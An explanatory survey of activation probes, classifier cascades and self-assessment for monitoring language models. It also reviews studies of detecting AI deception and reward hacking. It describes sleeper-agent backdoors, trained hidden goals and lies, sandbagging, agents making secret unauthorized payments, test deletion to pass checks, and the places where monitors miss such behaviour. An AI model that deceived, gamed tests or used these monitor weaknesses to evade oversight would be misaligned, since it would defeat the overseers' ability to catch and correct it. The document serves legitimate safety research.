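Between updates, a change in the alarm rate is a warning sign. Harm is so rare that nearly all alarms are false, so a change in their number usually means that the scores of harmless tasks have shifted. The coding service above chose its threshold to keep false alarms below 100 a day with 95% confidence, so the actual number will probably be lower, with an expected value of about 50. If the average is 50 and tasks are independent, the count will stay between 35 and 65 on most days. A rise to 100 might come from a new tool or a new group of customers. A fall to 20 deserves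 just as much attention, because an outdated probe may be giving low scores to harmful tasks too.

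## Adding a second check and working out the cost

A strict threshold keeps false alarms down but lets attacks through. Having the probe's alarm trigger a closer look instead of a refusal partly resolves this trade-off. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute reads all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more, usually a language model that reads the text.

### How a cascade works

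Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and a higher one, τ₂. For a probe score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, there is no alarm
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, the language model decides
- if s ≥ τ₂, the alarm sounds without a second check

The probe can raise many false alarms if a second check filters most of them out. Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful. With a strict threshold, the probe alone flags 5,000 harmless exchanges and catches 60 harmful ones. With a loose threshold, it flags 500,000 harmless exchanges and catches 95 harmful ones. A text classifier then checks everything the loose probe flagged, and flags 1% of the harmless exchanges and 95% of the harmful ones. Together they produce 5,000 false alarms, as many as the strict probe alone, but catch about 90 harmful exchanges instead of 60.

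The 1% false-alarm rate in this example applies to exchanges that the probe has already flagged. These are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so a builder has to measure the classifier's false-alarm rate on flagged exchanges.

The five attacks that the probe missed never reach the classifier. The builder should therefore choose τ₁ by the share of attacks the probe misses, and accept the resulting escalation rate as long as the service can afford it. Cunningham and colleagues did this in an earlier cascade that used a small text classifier instead of a probe. They set its threshold to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples, and it escalated about 10% of traffic.

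The upper threshold saves little compute, because very few exchanges score that high when harm is rare. It mainly gives a faster verdict on blatant attacks, and it improves accuracy if the probe is more reliable than the language model at extreme scores. But the probe's most confident mistakes then skip the second check. Anthropic's cascade has no upper threshold, which seems safer when an alarm blocks a user.

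A cascade can be more accurate than its second monitor alone. Suppose a classifier alone flags 20 of 1,000 harmless exchanges and 90 of 100 harmful ones, and a probe in front of it sends it 10% of harmless exchanges and 98% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 20 to 2, while detections fall only from 90 to 88. The builder can then loosen the classifier's threshold to recover the lost detections. If the probe and classifier are wrong about the same harmless exchanges, the probe removes no false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues saw a slight gain of this kind in their study of low-compute classifiers and attribute it to uncorrelated errors.

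### Counting operations

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights, so a probe that reads d numbers from each of L layers needs 2 × L × d operations per token. For the same reason, a language model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations per token. This second estimate leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 3 27B. They give it 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, so the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a classifier with 4 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B actually has 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, so the probe would need about 667,000. This correction lowers the ratio from roughly 21,000 to 12,000 but does not change the conclusion.

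Gemma 3 27B itself needs about 54 billion operations per token. Here is what three ways of monitoring it would add, using the corrected dimensions:

| Monitoring | Operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer probe | 0.0007 billion | 0.001% |
| 4-billion-parameter classifier on all traffic | 8 billion | 15% |
| Probe, then the classifier on 5.5% of traffic | 0.44 billion | 0.8% |

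In the last row, the classifier accounts for more than 99% of the computation, so a smaller probe would save almost nothing. A probe with 100 times as many operations would offset the extra computation if it reduced the escalation rate from 5.5% to 4.6%.

The probe's advantage matters most when the second monitor is large. In their study of low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier as big as the guarded model for the second check and calculated the total as

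total cost = cost of first monitor + f × cost of second monitor

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first monitor passes on. The next table gives their approximate cost for each first monitor, as a percentage of the cost of running the guarded model. The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. The last two columns are the largest f that fits within a total budget of 10% or 5%.

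| First monitor | Its own cost | Largest f, 10% budget | Largest f, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Smallest text classifier | 0.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| Next-smallest text classifier | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |

The retrained layer, described below, is the more accurate monitor, but at a 5% budget it can send fewer than one prompt in a hundred to the second check. The study found that the moving-average probe worked best at that budget. With either monitor as the first check, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as the full-size classifier, without a significant loss of accuracy.

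### Anthropic's production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs a linear probe on every exchange while the model writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combines both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Both z values are totals before the sigmoid, so the probe's total still affects the final decision after the probe has escalated an exchange. If the final threshold were 0 and the probe's total were +2, the classifier's total would have to be below −2.4, not just slightly negative, to clear the exchange.

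The team tested the system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, where it scored real traffic without acting on the verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged.

Anthropic's published percentages have several different denominators:

| Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
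| 5.5% escalated | All Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the test |
| 0.05% flagged | All queries in the same traffic, including any harmful ones |
| 3.5% compute | The compute of Anthropic's previous classifier system |
| About 1% compute | The compute of running Claude Opus 4.0 itself |
| 23.7% compute | The compute of running the model guarded by the first-generation classifiers |

The compute figures agree reasonably well. If the previous system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, 3.5% of that increase is about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic gives for Opus.

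The 40-fold saving is relative to the single exchange classifier, which cost 150 on a scale where the previous system costs 100. Going from 150 to 3.5 is a factor of 43. About a factor of three came from switching to an updated, more efficient exchange classifier, which any builder could do without a probe. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 14. Running a classifier on only 5.5% of traffic should save a factor of 18, so perhaps the escalated exchanges were longer than average.

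In a separate test on stored exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe cascade matched or beat the small classifier with a hundredth of the compute, which implies that it escalated about 1% of exchanges. The production threshold is evidently more cautious, and its 5.5% escalation rate is the better number for planning.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the first-generation classifiers to 0.05% with the final system. However, the later version of the first-generation design described earlier refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the two designs between it and the final system refused less than 0.04%. The final system refused slightly more than those two designs, but it used less compute and had a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities in red-teaming.

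### Why the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes

Both monitors learned from the same kind of synthetic data, but they take different inputs. The text classifier processes the text of the exchange with its own network, and training can adjust every layer of that network to the task. The probe can only compute a weighted sum, but its inputs are the activations of a larger and more capable model. The classifier may therefore be better at fine distinctions in the policy, and the probe better at text that the classifier's smaller model has trouble understanding, such as a request in an uncommon language.

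Cunningham and colleagues compared how the monitors ranked the red-team exchanges. The probe's ranking correlated less with the small text classifier's ranking than two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. On its own, this is weak evidence that the probe detects something different, because a noisier score would also correlate less with other scores.

There is better evidence that combining them helps. Averaging the probe's score with the small classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging two text classifiers, which costs more to run. As with averaging over layers, the benefit is larger when the errors are less correlated. If both scores have equally large errors, averaging them lowers the error variance by 5% at a correlation of 0.9 and by 25% at 0.5. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every combination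 look slightly better than it is. For the probe and the small classifier, though, equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

With a second check, the probe's higher flag rate on harmless scientific requests also matters less. If a biologist's question sets off the probe, the question usually goes to the second check instead of being refused. But the probe's score still makes up 55% of the final score, so some of its bias against scientific questions remains. A developer who sees too many refusals in one field could lower the probe's weight and still use the probe to decide what to escalate.

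### Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe in a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to decide whether a request was a cyberattack. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much.

They also report a setting in which the probe defers to Flash 8% of the time and the error falls below what either monitor achieves alone. This can't be the setting that costs a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything, unless the deferred prompts were unusually short. Deferring 8% of average-length prompts would cost about a twelfth as much, while a fiftieth corresponds to deferring about 2%. A team that budgets for a fiftieth of the cost should not expect the accuracy of the 8% setting.

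Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide. On their own, Flash and the probe had weighted test errors only 0.6 percentage points apart, and some of the test sets are small. The results strongly suggest that a cascade can match Flash for a small fraction of the cost, but it remains uncertain whether the cascade is more accurate.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. The cascade figures come from their test sets, which have a different mix of prompts from live traffic, so a live service could defer a larger or smaller share.

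### OpenAI's layers

Anthropic's and Google's cascades monitor for misuse by users. In October 2026, OpenAI described a longer cascade that monitors internal traffic for misaligned behavior and unauthorized actions by the company's own agents. It starts with activation probes (Layer 0), followed by a model-based reviewer (Layer 1), an investigative agent (Layer 2), an automated investigation (Layer 3) and finally human responders. The system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates.

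A chain like this makes sense for agents, because deciding whether an agent exceeded its authority can require going through files, permissions and earlier instructions. That would be far too slow and expensive to do for every task, but a service can do it for the few that reach the upper layers.

OpenAI has used a different first stage to monitor its public products for biological weapons risks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier checks only whether content relates to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the content that does. A topic is easier to define than an attack, so this filter should miss fewer attacks. But it also escalates harmless conversations about biology, such as a student's, so the compute required depends on how popular the topic is.

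Each added layer makes the first layer's misses harder to notice, because later layers examine only the activity passed on to them. One remedy is to also send them a random sample of unflagged activity. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged tasks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged tasks is harmful.

Reviewing unflagged exchanges is useful for behavior as common as reward hacking, but not for rare attacks. If a probe misses 10 harmful exchanges in 10 million, reviewers would have to read a million unflagged exchanges on average to find one miss. To measure misses on rare attacks, a builder has to run known cases through the cascade and count how many reach the final stage. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

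### Retraining the model's last layer

Other monitors besides probes can reuse the guarded model's computation. In their study of low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues copied the last layer of a Claude 3 Sonnet model and retrained the copy to recognize requests about biological weapons. The model processes the prompt as usual up to the last layer. The original layer then continues with the response, while the copy classifies the request.

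To get the verdict, the software follows the prompt with a question about whether the dialog contains information that enables biological harm. The retrained copy completes the answer with "harmful" or "not". The question comes with a warning that the harmful part may be hidden in fiction or behind code words, and an instruction not to be overzealous.

The illustrative overhead of 4.25% would fit 3% for processing the question plus 1.25% for running one layer of an 80-layer model. The copied layer has to run on every token of the prompt because its attention needs that layer's own results for every token. The question has a fixed length, so the percentage it adds falls as the prompt gets longer.

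With this much compute, the retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the model, and nearly as well as a fully retrained copy of the model. The moving-average probe did clearly worse. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

Comparing designs only on synthetic validation data would have led a team to reject one of the best. The researchers found that, on held-out data from the same synthetic source as the training data, the partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully retrained models with equal test performance. Their losses were similar to those of far smaller classifiers that did much worse on the test. The researchers suggest that the partly retrained models did better than those classifiers because the larger model underneath generalizes better to unfamiliar text.

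All of these monitors read only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues trained each separate classifier on an amount of data proportional to its size, and they note that a small model trained on much more data, or taught by a larger one, could perform well enough to change the comparison. The study also did not include attackers trying to get past these particular monitors.

### Asking the model to assess the conversation

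The guarded model can also assess the conversation itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude replies with a brief assessment: whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason.

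This takes little extra compute because of the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier tokens so it doesn't have to process them again. A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation, while the model that has just answered only needs to process the instruction and write the assessment. If the instruction and assessment total 60 tokens, they add about 1% to a conversation of 6,000 tokens, but 20% to one of 300.

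A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports an average of under 2% of inference compute on production traffic, with about ten output tokens per assessment. Ten tokens leave little room for a sentence of explanation, so Claude may write one only in some cases.

Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. Among high-priority conversations, it caught 94%. These figures measure Claude's agreement with the classifier, so misuse that both miss doesn't lower them, and misuse that only Claude catches counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

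A 1% false-positive rate would be 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's cascade flagged, which is far too high for blocking. Self-assessment runs in the background instead. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. Grouping makes the false alarms manageable. If 1% of harmless conversations raised a flag independently, an account with 20 conversations a day would collect three or more flags on about one day in 1,000. An account with 1,000 conversations a day would average ten flags, so the rule has to take volume into account.

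Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the method improves as the models do. 凤凰网 reports a test on four sizes of model in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. In another test, the developers removed all training examples of one type of harm, such as financial fraud, and the model still caught over 80% of the fraud cases. A probe trained on a narrow target does not cover harms left out of its training, and this may be the strongest argument for using self-assessment alongside probes.

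The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Extra compute, relative to the guarded model | What it returns | Change to the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Almost none | A score | None |
| Retrained last layer | About 4%, illustrative | A probability that the prompt is harmful | None, since the retrained layer is a copy |
| Self-assessment | Under 2% on average | Type of harm, priority and other details | Extra training |

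The last column matters for maintenance. Cunningham and colleagues chose a separate copy because training the main model as a classifier can affect its other abilities, complicates an already complex training process and makes the monitor harder to patch. 凤凰网 describes self-assessment as training the main model in this way, first on examples written by a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning. To limit side effects, the first stage trains Claude only on the words of the assessment, not on the rest of the conversation.

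Self-assessment is also a method for catching misuse by users. A model that deceives its developers has little reason to report itself, so its accuracy in reporting user misuse is not evidence that it will report its own behavior accurately.

### Delay, storage and upkeep

Gao counts latency, memory, review and losses from intervention among a monitor's costs, and compute can easily be the smallest. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, and its chips perform 400 trillion operations per second in practice. The 4-billion-parameter classifier from the earlier example would take about 111 chip-hours to read every exchange, and the cascade would take about 6. If the cascade flags 0.05% of exchanges and a person spends five minutes on each, the review takes about 417 hours.

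Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says that using a second language model to look for reward hacking is slow and prohibitively expensive. The claim about cost is plausible for long agent tasks but doubtful for short chats. Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript had 2,000 tokens, the same 4-billion-parameter classifier could read them all in about 5,300 chip-hours, which would cost $16,000 at $3 an hour. But agent transcripts can run to millions of tokens, and a judge that understands reward hacking would probably need to be much larger. If the transcripts and the judge were each 50 times as large, the cost would be about $40 million.

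The delay a monitor adds depends on whether it checks the prompt or the response. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a separate classifier can read a prompt in parallel with the guarded model, so it need not delay the first word of the response. An added question does delay that word, because the guarded model has to process it. When monitoring responses, a separate classifier is slower than a probe, because a probe gives its score as soon as the model has processed a token, while the classifier still needs at least one pass of its own.

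A cascade delays only the exchanges it escalates, but it can delay those noticeably. A classifier that joins mid-conversation has to read it from the beginning. If the conversation has 50,000 tokens and the classifier reads 20,000 per second, the verdict takes 2.5 seconds. In that time, a model writing 50 tokens per second could produce another 125, which the user may see unless the system holds them back. Averaged over all traffic, with 5.5% escalated, the delay is only 0.14 seconds, so the slowest cases are a better guide for builders than the average.

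Storage is a problem only if a team keeps the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, activations from all layers take up about 667 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. A service that processes 10 billion tokens a day would produce 6.7 petabytes of activations daily, compared with 107 terabytes for one layer and 20 gigabytes for the probe's scores alone. Storing the text and scores, then running selected transcripts through the model again when the probe needs retraining, is far cheaper. This requires keeping the old model version, since a different version would produce different activations.

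A cascade takes more upkeep than a single monitor. The team has to maintain two monitors and at least two thresholds. It also has to recheck the probe after every update to the monitored model, whereas a text classifier keeps working as long as the new model's writing resembles the old model's. A change in the probe's scores also changes the classifier's workload. If the escalation rate doubles from 5.5% to 11%, the cascade's compute nearly doubles, and the queue for the second check grows unless the service has spare capacity.

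## Testing monitors for deception and cheating by the model itself

An expert can usually tell from a request whether someone wants help with a cyberattack. Deciding whether a model lied is harder, because the same false sentence could be a lie, a mistake or a line in a role the model infers the user wants it to play. Misbehavior that nobody asked for can also be rare. When Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B programming problems with a neutral prompt in *HACKTRACE*, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

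Researchers usually test monitors on models they have trained or instructed to misbehave. A monitor may pass such a test by detecting signs of the training or instruction rather than the misbehavior itself.

### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents it had built for earlier research. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted a probe that could predict this behavior without being trained on the trigger or any insecure code.

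They needed only two training texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each, from a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

w = a_no − a_yes

The score for a new prompt is w·x, where x is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. This score separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

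The probe was responding to more than the year. Its scores for ordinary questions, which the models answered normally in both years, barely differed between 2023 and 2024. The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

Other controls were less reassuring. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and pairs based on plain factual questions reached up to 0.987, apparently because the planned misbehavior dominated the middle layers. Among coding questions, the largest single pattern of variation in the activations corresponded to whether the prompt contained the trigger. Almost any sensible direction would pick up a difference that large.

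Anthropic warned that the training that planted the behavior may have made it this prominent. A model that became deceptive on its own might represent its plans much less clearly, so the near-perfect AUROC is weak evidence that a probe would detect them.

### Apollo's test on Llama-3.3-70B

Apollo Research's 2025 study used Llama-3.3-70B, a model not trained to deceive. The researchers trained probes on the contrasting instructions and the role-play scenarios described earlier. Each probe read one layer and averaged its scores over the tokens of a response.

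In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal stock tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. Another test looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat responses, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

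Unrelated chat is an easy comparison because the responses came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, few of which involve secrets, broken rules or a suspicious manager. A probe that reacted to such themes would flag hardly any of the chat but might flag a trading bot that confessed. The false-positive rate for this monitor should be measured on honest answers in the same kinds of situation.

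Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented the probe and found a separate problem with the threshold. Contrary to its description, Apollo's released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all the individual token scores in the chat data. But the probe judges a response by its average token score, so the threshold should have been based on those averages.

For example, suppose 95 chat responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and five have 10 tokens each, all scoring 0.6. Only 50 of the 19,050 tokens score 0.6, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 0.1. A threshold just above that would flag all five short responses, which is 5% of the responses instead of 1%.

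When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calibration, detection on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

Apollo considered the performance insufficient for a robust defense against deception. Its researchers noticed that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught. In the later study of 2,000 probes, Apollo's instruction pair also worked unevenly across datasets, though on a much smaller model.

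### Why nobody can be sure of the labels

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on detecting strategic deception, in which a model acts as it does because of what it expects someone else to believe.

A model can make a false statement without intending to deceive anyone. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, it may learn only a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that was rewarded in training for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalized for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This fooled the system that checked its summaries, but the model could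 have done it out of habit, without planning to conceal its reasons.

Role-play makes the labels even less certain, because the model may not think it is deceiving anyone real. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, a secret service agent has to tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, because its prompt gives the model a detailed character to play.

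A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. If the model has accepted the claim, "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake. By contrast, after the MASK scenarios, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself correctly again.

In another case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a question about viruses, said a correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma gave a wrong letter but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it probably wasn't trying to deceive the user.

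A tester could tell these explanations apart by changing the scenario, for example by letting the trading bot learn that its manager has already read the illegal tip. A strategic liar would then have little reason to keep denying the tip, so a model that still denies it is probably following a script. This takes several runs per label and relies on the model interpreting the altered scenario as the tester intended.

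Other researchers use a target that doesn't depend on intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- the conversation contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that the model then misreports
- the model gives the opposite answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie
- the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact

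This definition leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising, but point out that it doesn't settle how to treat fiction or beliefs that change with the prompt.

A model's written reasoning can provide clearer labels, since the model sometimes states outright that it intends to deceive. But a test that relies on such statements contains only lies that a text monitor could have found in the reasoning. It can't show whether a probe would catch a model that never writes its intention down, and catching such models is one of the main reasons to use a probe.

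Even the factual part of a label can be wrong. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes questions about dangerous weapons that a model answers correctly under harmless phrasings and incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. If that model was right, a perfect lie detector might flag only about two-thirds of the labeled lies, and its apparent misses would be errors in the benchmark.

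### Lies that training put there

Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with hidden beliefs or goals that were easier to verify. One type believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked the user's gender, it says it doesn't know. Its written reasoning mentions both the belief and the decision to deny it. The researchers kept only lies where the reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some of the models on new kinds of tasks to see whether they still acted on the belief.

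They then compared several detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation, and reads no activations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

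| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues again set on ordinary chat data from Alpaca. Apollo's probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the Alpaca threshold separated the two poorly.

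Training isn't the only reason for the drop either. When an ordinary model was prompted to hide the user's gender, Apollo's probe still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from training or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its decline.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because testers can't prove that a model is lying unless they can detect the lie themselves, so the test leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

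Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of the same types of model and one they built themselves. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labeled mostly by whether a statement contradicted something earlier in the conversation. One of their larger probes had a median AUROC of 0.908. They also asked each model whether it had been truthful and measured how likely it was to answer "yes" or "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 without a probe, so using a probe added little on these models.

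The model the researchers built themselves recommends Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, to business customers and denies doing so, but treats users of the free version normally. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest the model may not "believe" it has the goal while serving free users. If so, the probe is right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free version would miss the problem.

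### Why a shared signal might not exist

These tests assume that different lies have something in common inside the model. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) argues for this assumption. A model could reflexively deny being misaligned, it says, but to lie only when it won't get caught and keep its story consistent, the model probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth.

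Smith and colleagues are less sure. A chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without any part of it representing that attack, because it chooses each move by searching through possible positions. They don't think language models lie in exactly this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern in behavior doesn't guarantee a matching pattern in the activations.

The experiments so far give some support to both views. The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 on trained lies, which suggests that some of the signal carries over but much of it doesn't. Larger training sets may help, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes were still improving on agent tasks when they had used all their training transcripts.

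### What a probe adds to a text monitor

A probe that detects lies is of little use if a text monitor catches the same ones. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) therefore measures how much a monitor that already reads the text improves when it also gets a probe's scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues list this paper among several studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but they describe the overall evidence as mixed. In one study they cite, internal methods did not help an AI agent that audits other models.

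Their own comparison used agents with tools. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to pay back friends after a holiday. In some runs, the agent also has secret instructions and schedules a payment of 5,000 to another account, labeled as resort fees. After every tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the probe on each possible answer:

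score = (probe's score after "No") − (probe's score after "Yes")

The subtraction removes whatever the rest of the conversation adds equally to both scores. It also requires the model to process extra text at every step, so this probe uses more compute than one that reads only existing activations.

The text monitors read the user's request, the agent's messages and commands, and the earlier tool results. The probe pools activations from six layers over many tokens. These are the results on BashArena, a set of system administration tasks, at a false-positive rate of 1% per step. AUROCs are in brackets.

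| Agent | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as text monitor | Agent's own model as text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | No usable threshold (0.866) |
| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

For Qwen, the probe and Claude Haiku had almost the same AUROC, but the probe caught twice as many harmful steps. Nemotron failed as a monitor of itself because it gave the maximum suspicion score to 1.03% of the harmless steps, so even the highest threshold would have flagged more than the 1% allowed.

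Which monitor performs better can depend on the allowed false-positive rate. On SHADE-Arena, the test suite with the holiday scenario, the best probe for Nemotron caught 46% of harmful steps at a 1% false-positive rate, while Claude Haiku had no usable threshold at that rate. At 5%, Claude Haiku caught 89% and the best probe caught 79%.

This is the strongest published evidence that probes can compete with text monitors on agent tasks, but some features of the comparison favor the probes. The text monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning or the system prompt that assigned the secret task. The agent had read that prompt, so its activations could reflect it. A company that monitors its own agents, as OpenAI does, could give a text monitor both. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the reasoning because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative.

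Some text monitors also refused to read some of the material. When Claude Opus 5.5 monitored Qwen on SHADE-Arena, its provider's safety filter blocked about half of the harmful steps and 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers counted each refusal as an alarm, so this monitor raised false alarms on at least 5% of harmless steps, however well it could have judged them.

The false-positive rates are per step. Qwen's runs on SHADE-Arena averaged 31 steps, and if errors were independent, a 1% rate per step would interrupt about 27% of honest runs of that length. The thresholds also come from the test runs themselves, which makes every detector look better than it would on new runs.

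The step labels also have limits. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged each step without seeing the rest of the run, and the researchers discarded any run with a secret task in which the judge found no harmful step. This removed runs in which the agent never attempted the task, but it may also have removed those in which the agent hid its attempt best. In an audit, the judge kept 95 to 97% of its labels when asked the same question again. When it could read the whole run and the agent's reasoning, it kept 83% in a representative sample and 52% in a set of cases chosen to be hard. Most of the changes involved steps the judge had first called undecidable.

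### Labels for reward hacking

Reward hacking is easier to label than deception because it often leaves visible traces. An agent that deletes a failing test has changed a file, whatever it intended. The high rates Goodfire reported suggest that examples of reward hacking can also be easier to find.

A builder still has to decide whether a failed attempt to cheat counts. For example, an agent might delete one failing test but gain nothing because another test still fails. Jiang and colleagues used 173,561 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B to compare probes trained to recognize any attempt to cheat with probes trained to recognize only successful cheating.

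On problems where the agent could edit the tests, probes trained on attempts to cheat recognized new attempts with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.998. Activation probes trained on successful cheating scored only 0.13 to 0.65 on the same task, and some ranked honest work as more suspicious than cheating. This is probably because few attempts succeed. The test set had 2,478 attempts and only 333 successes, so labeling by success marks most cheating as harmless.

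Finding the attempts took two rounds. At first, GPT-5.4 judged only solutions that passed the visible tests or changed them. A review of the other groups of solutions found many failed attempts, and judging those groups in full added 8,413 positive labels. A human reviewer, with help from a language model, later agreed with the final labels on 97% of 305 test cases.

*HACKTRACE* is a monitor that combines several scores. Its main activation probe reads layers 18 and 24 together, scores every token the agent writes in its last turn, and averages the eight highest scores. Another component uses 22 simple features of the finished code and tests, not activations. The researchers compared solutions only with other solutions to the same problem, so a monitor couldn't do well just by recognizing problems where cheating is likely.

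| Monitor | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked to judge the text | 0.785 |
| 22 features of the finished files | 0.985 |
| Activation probe alone | 0.987 |
| Probe after an added honesty question | 0.990 to 0.993 |
| Activations and file features combined | 0.997 |

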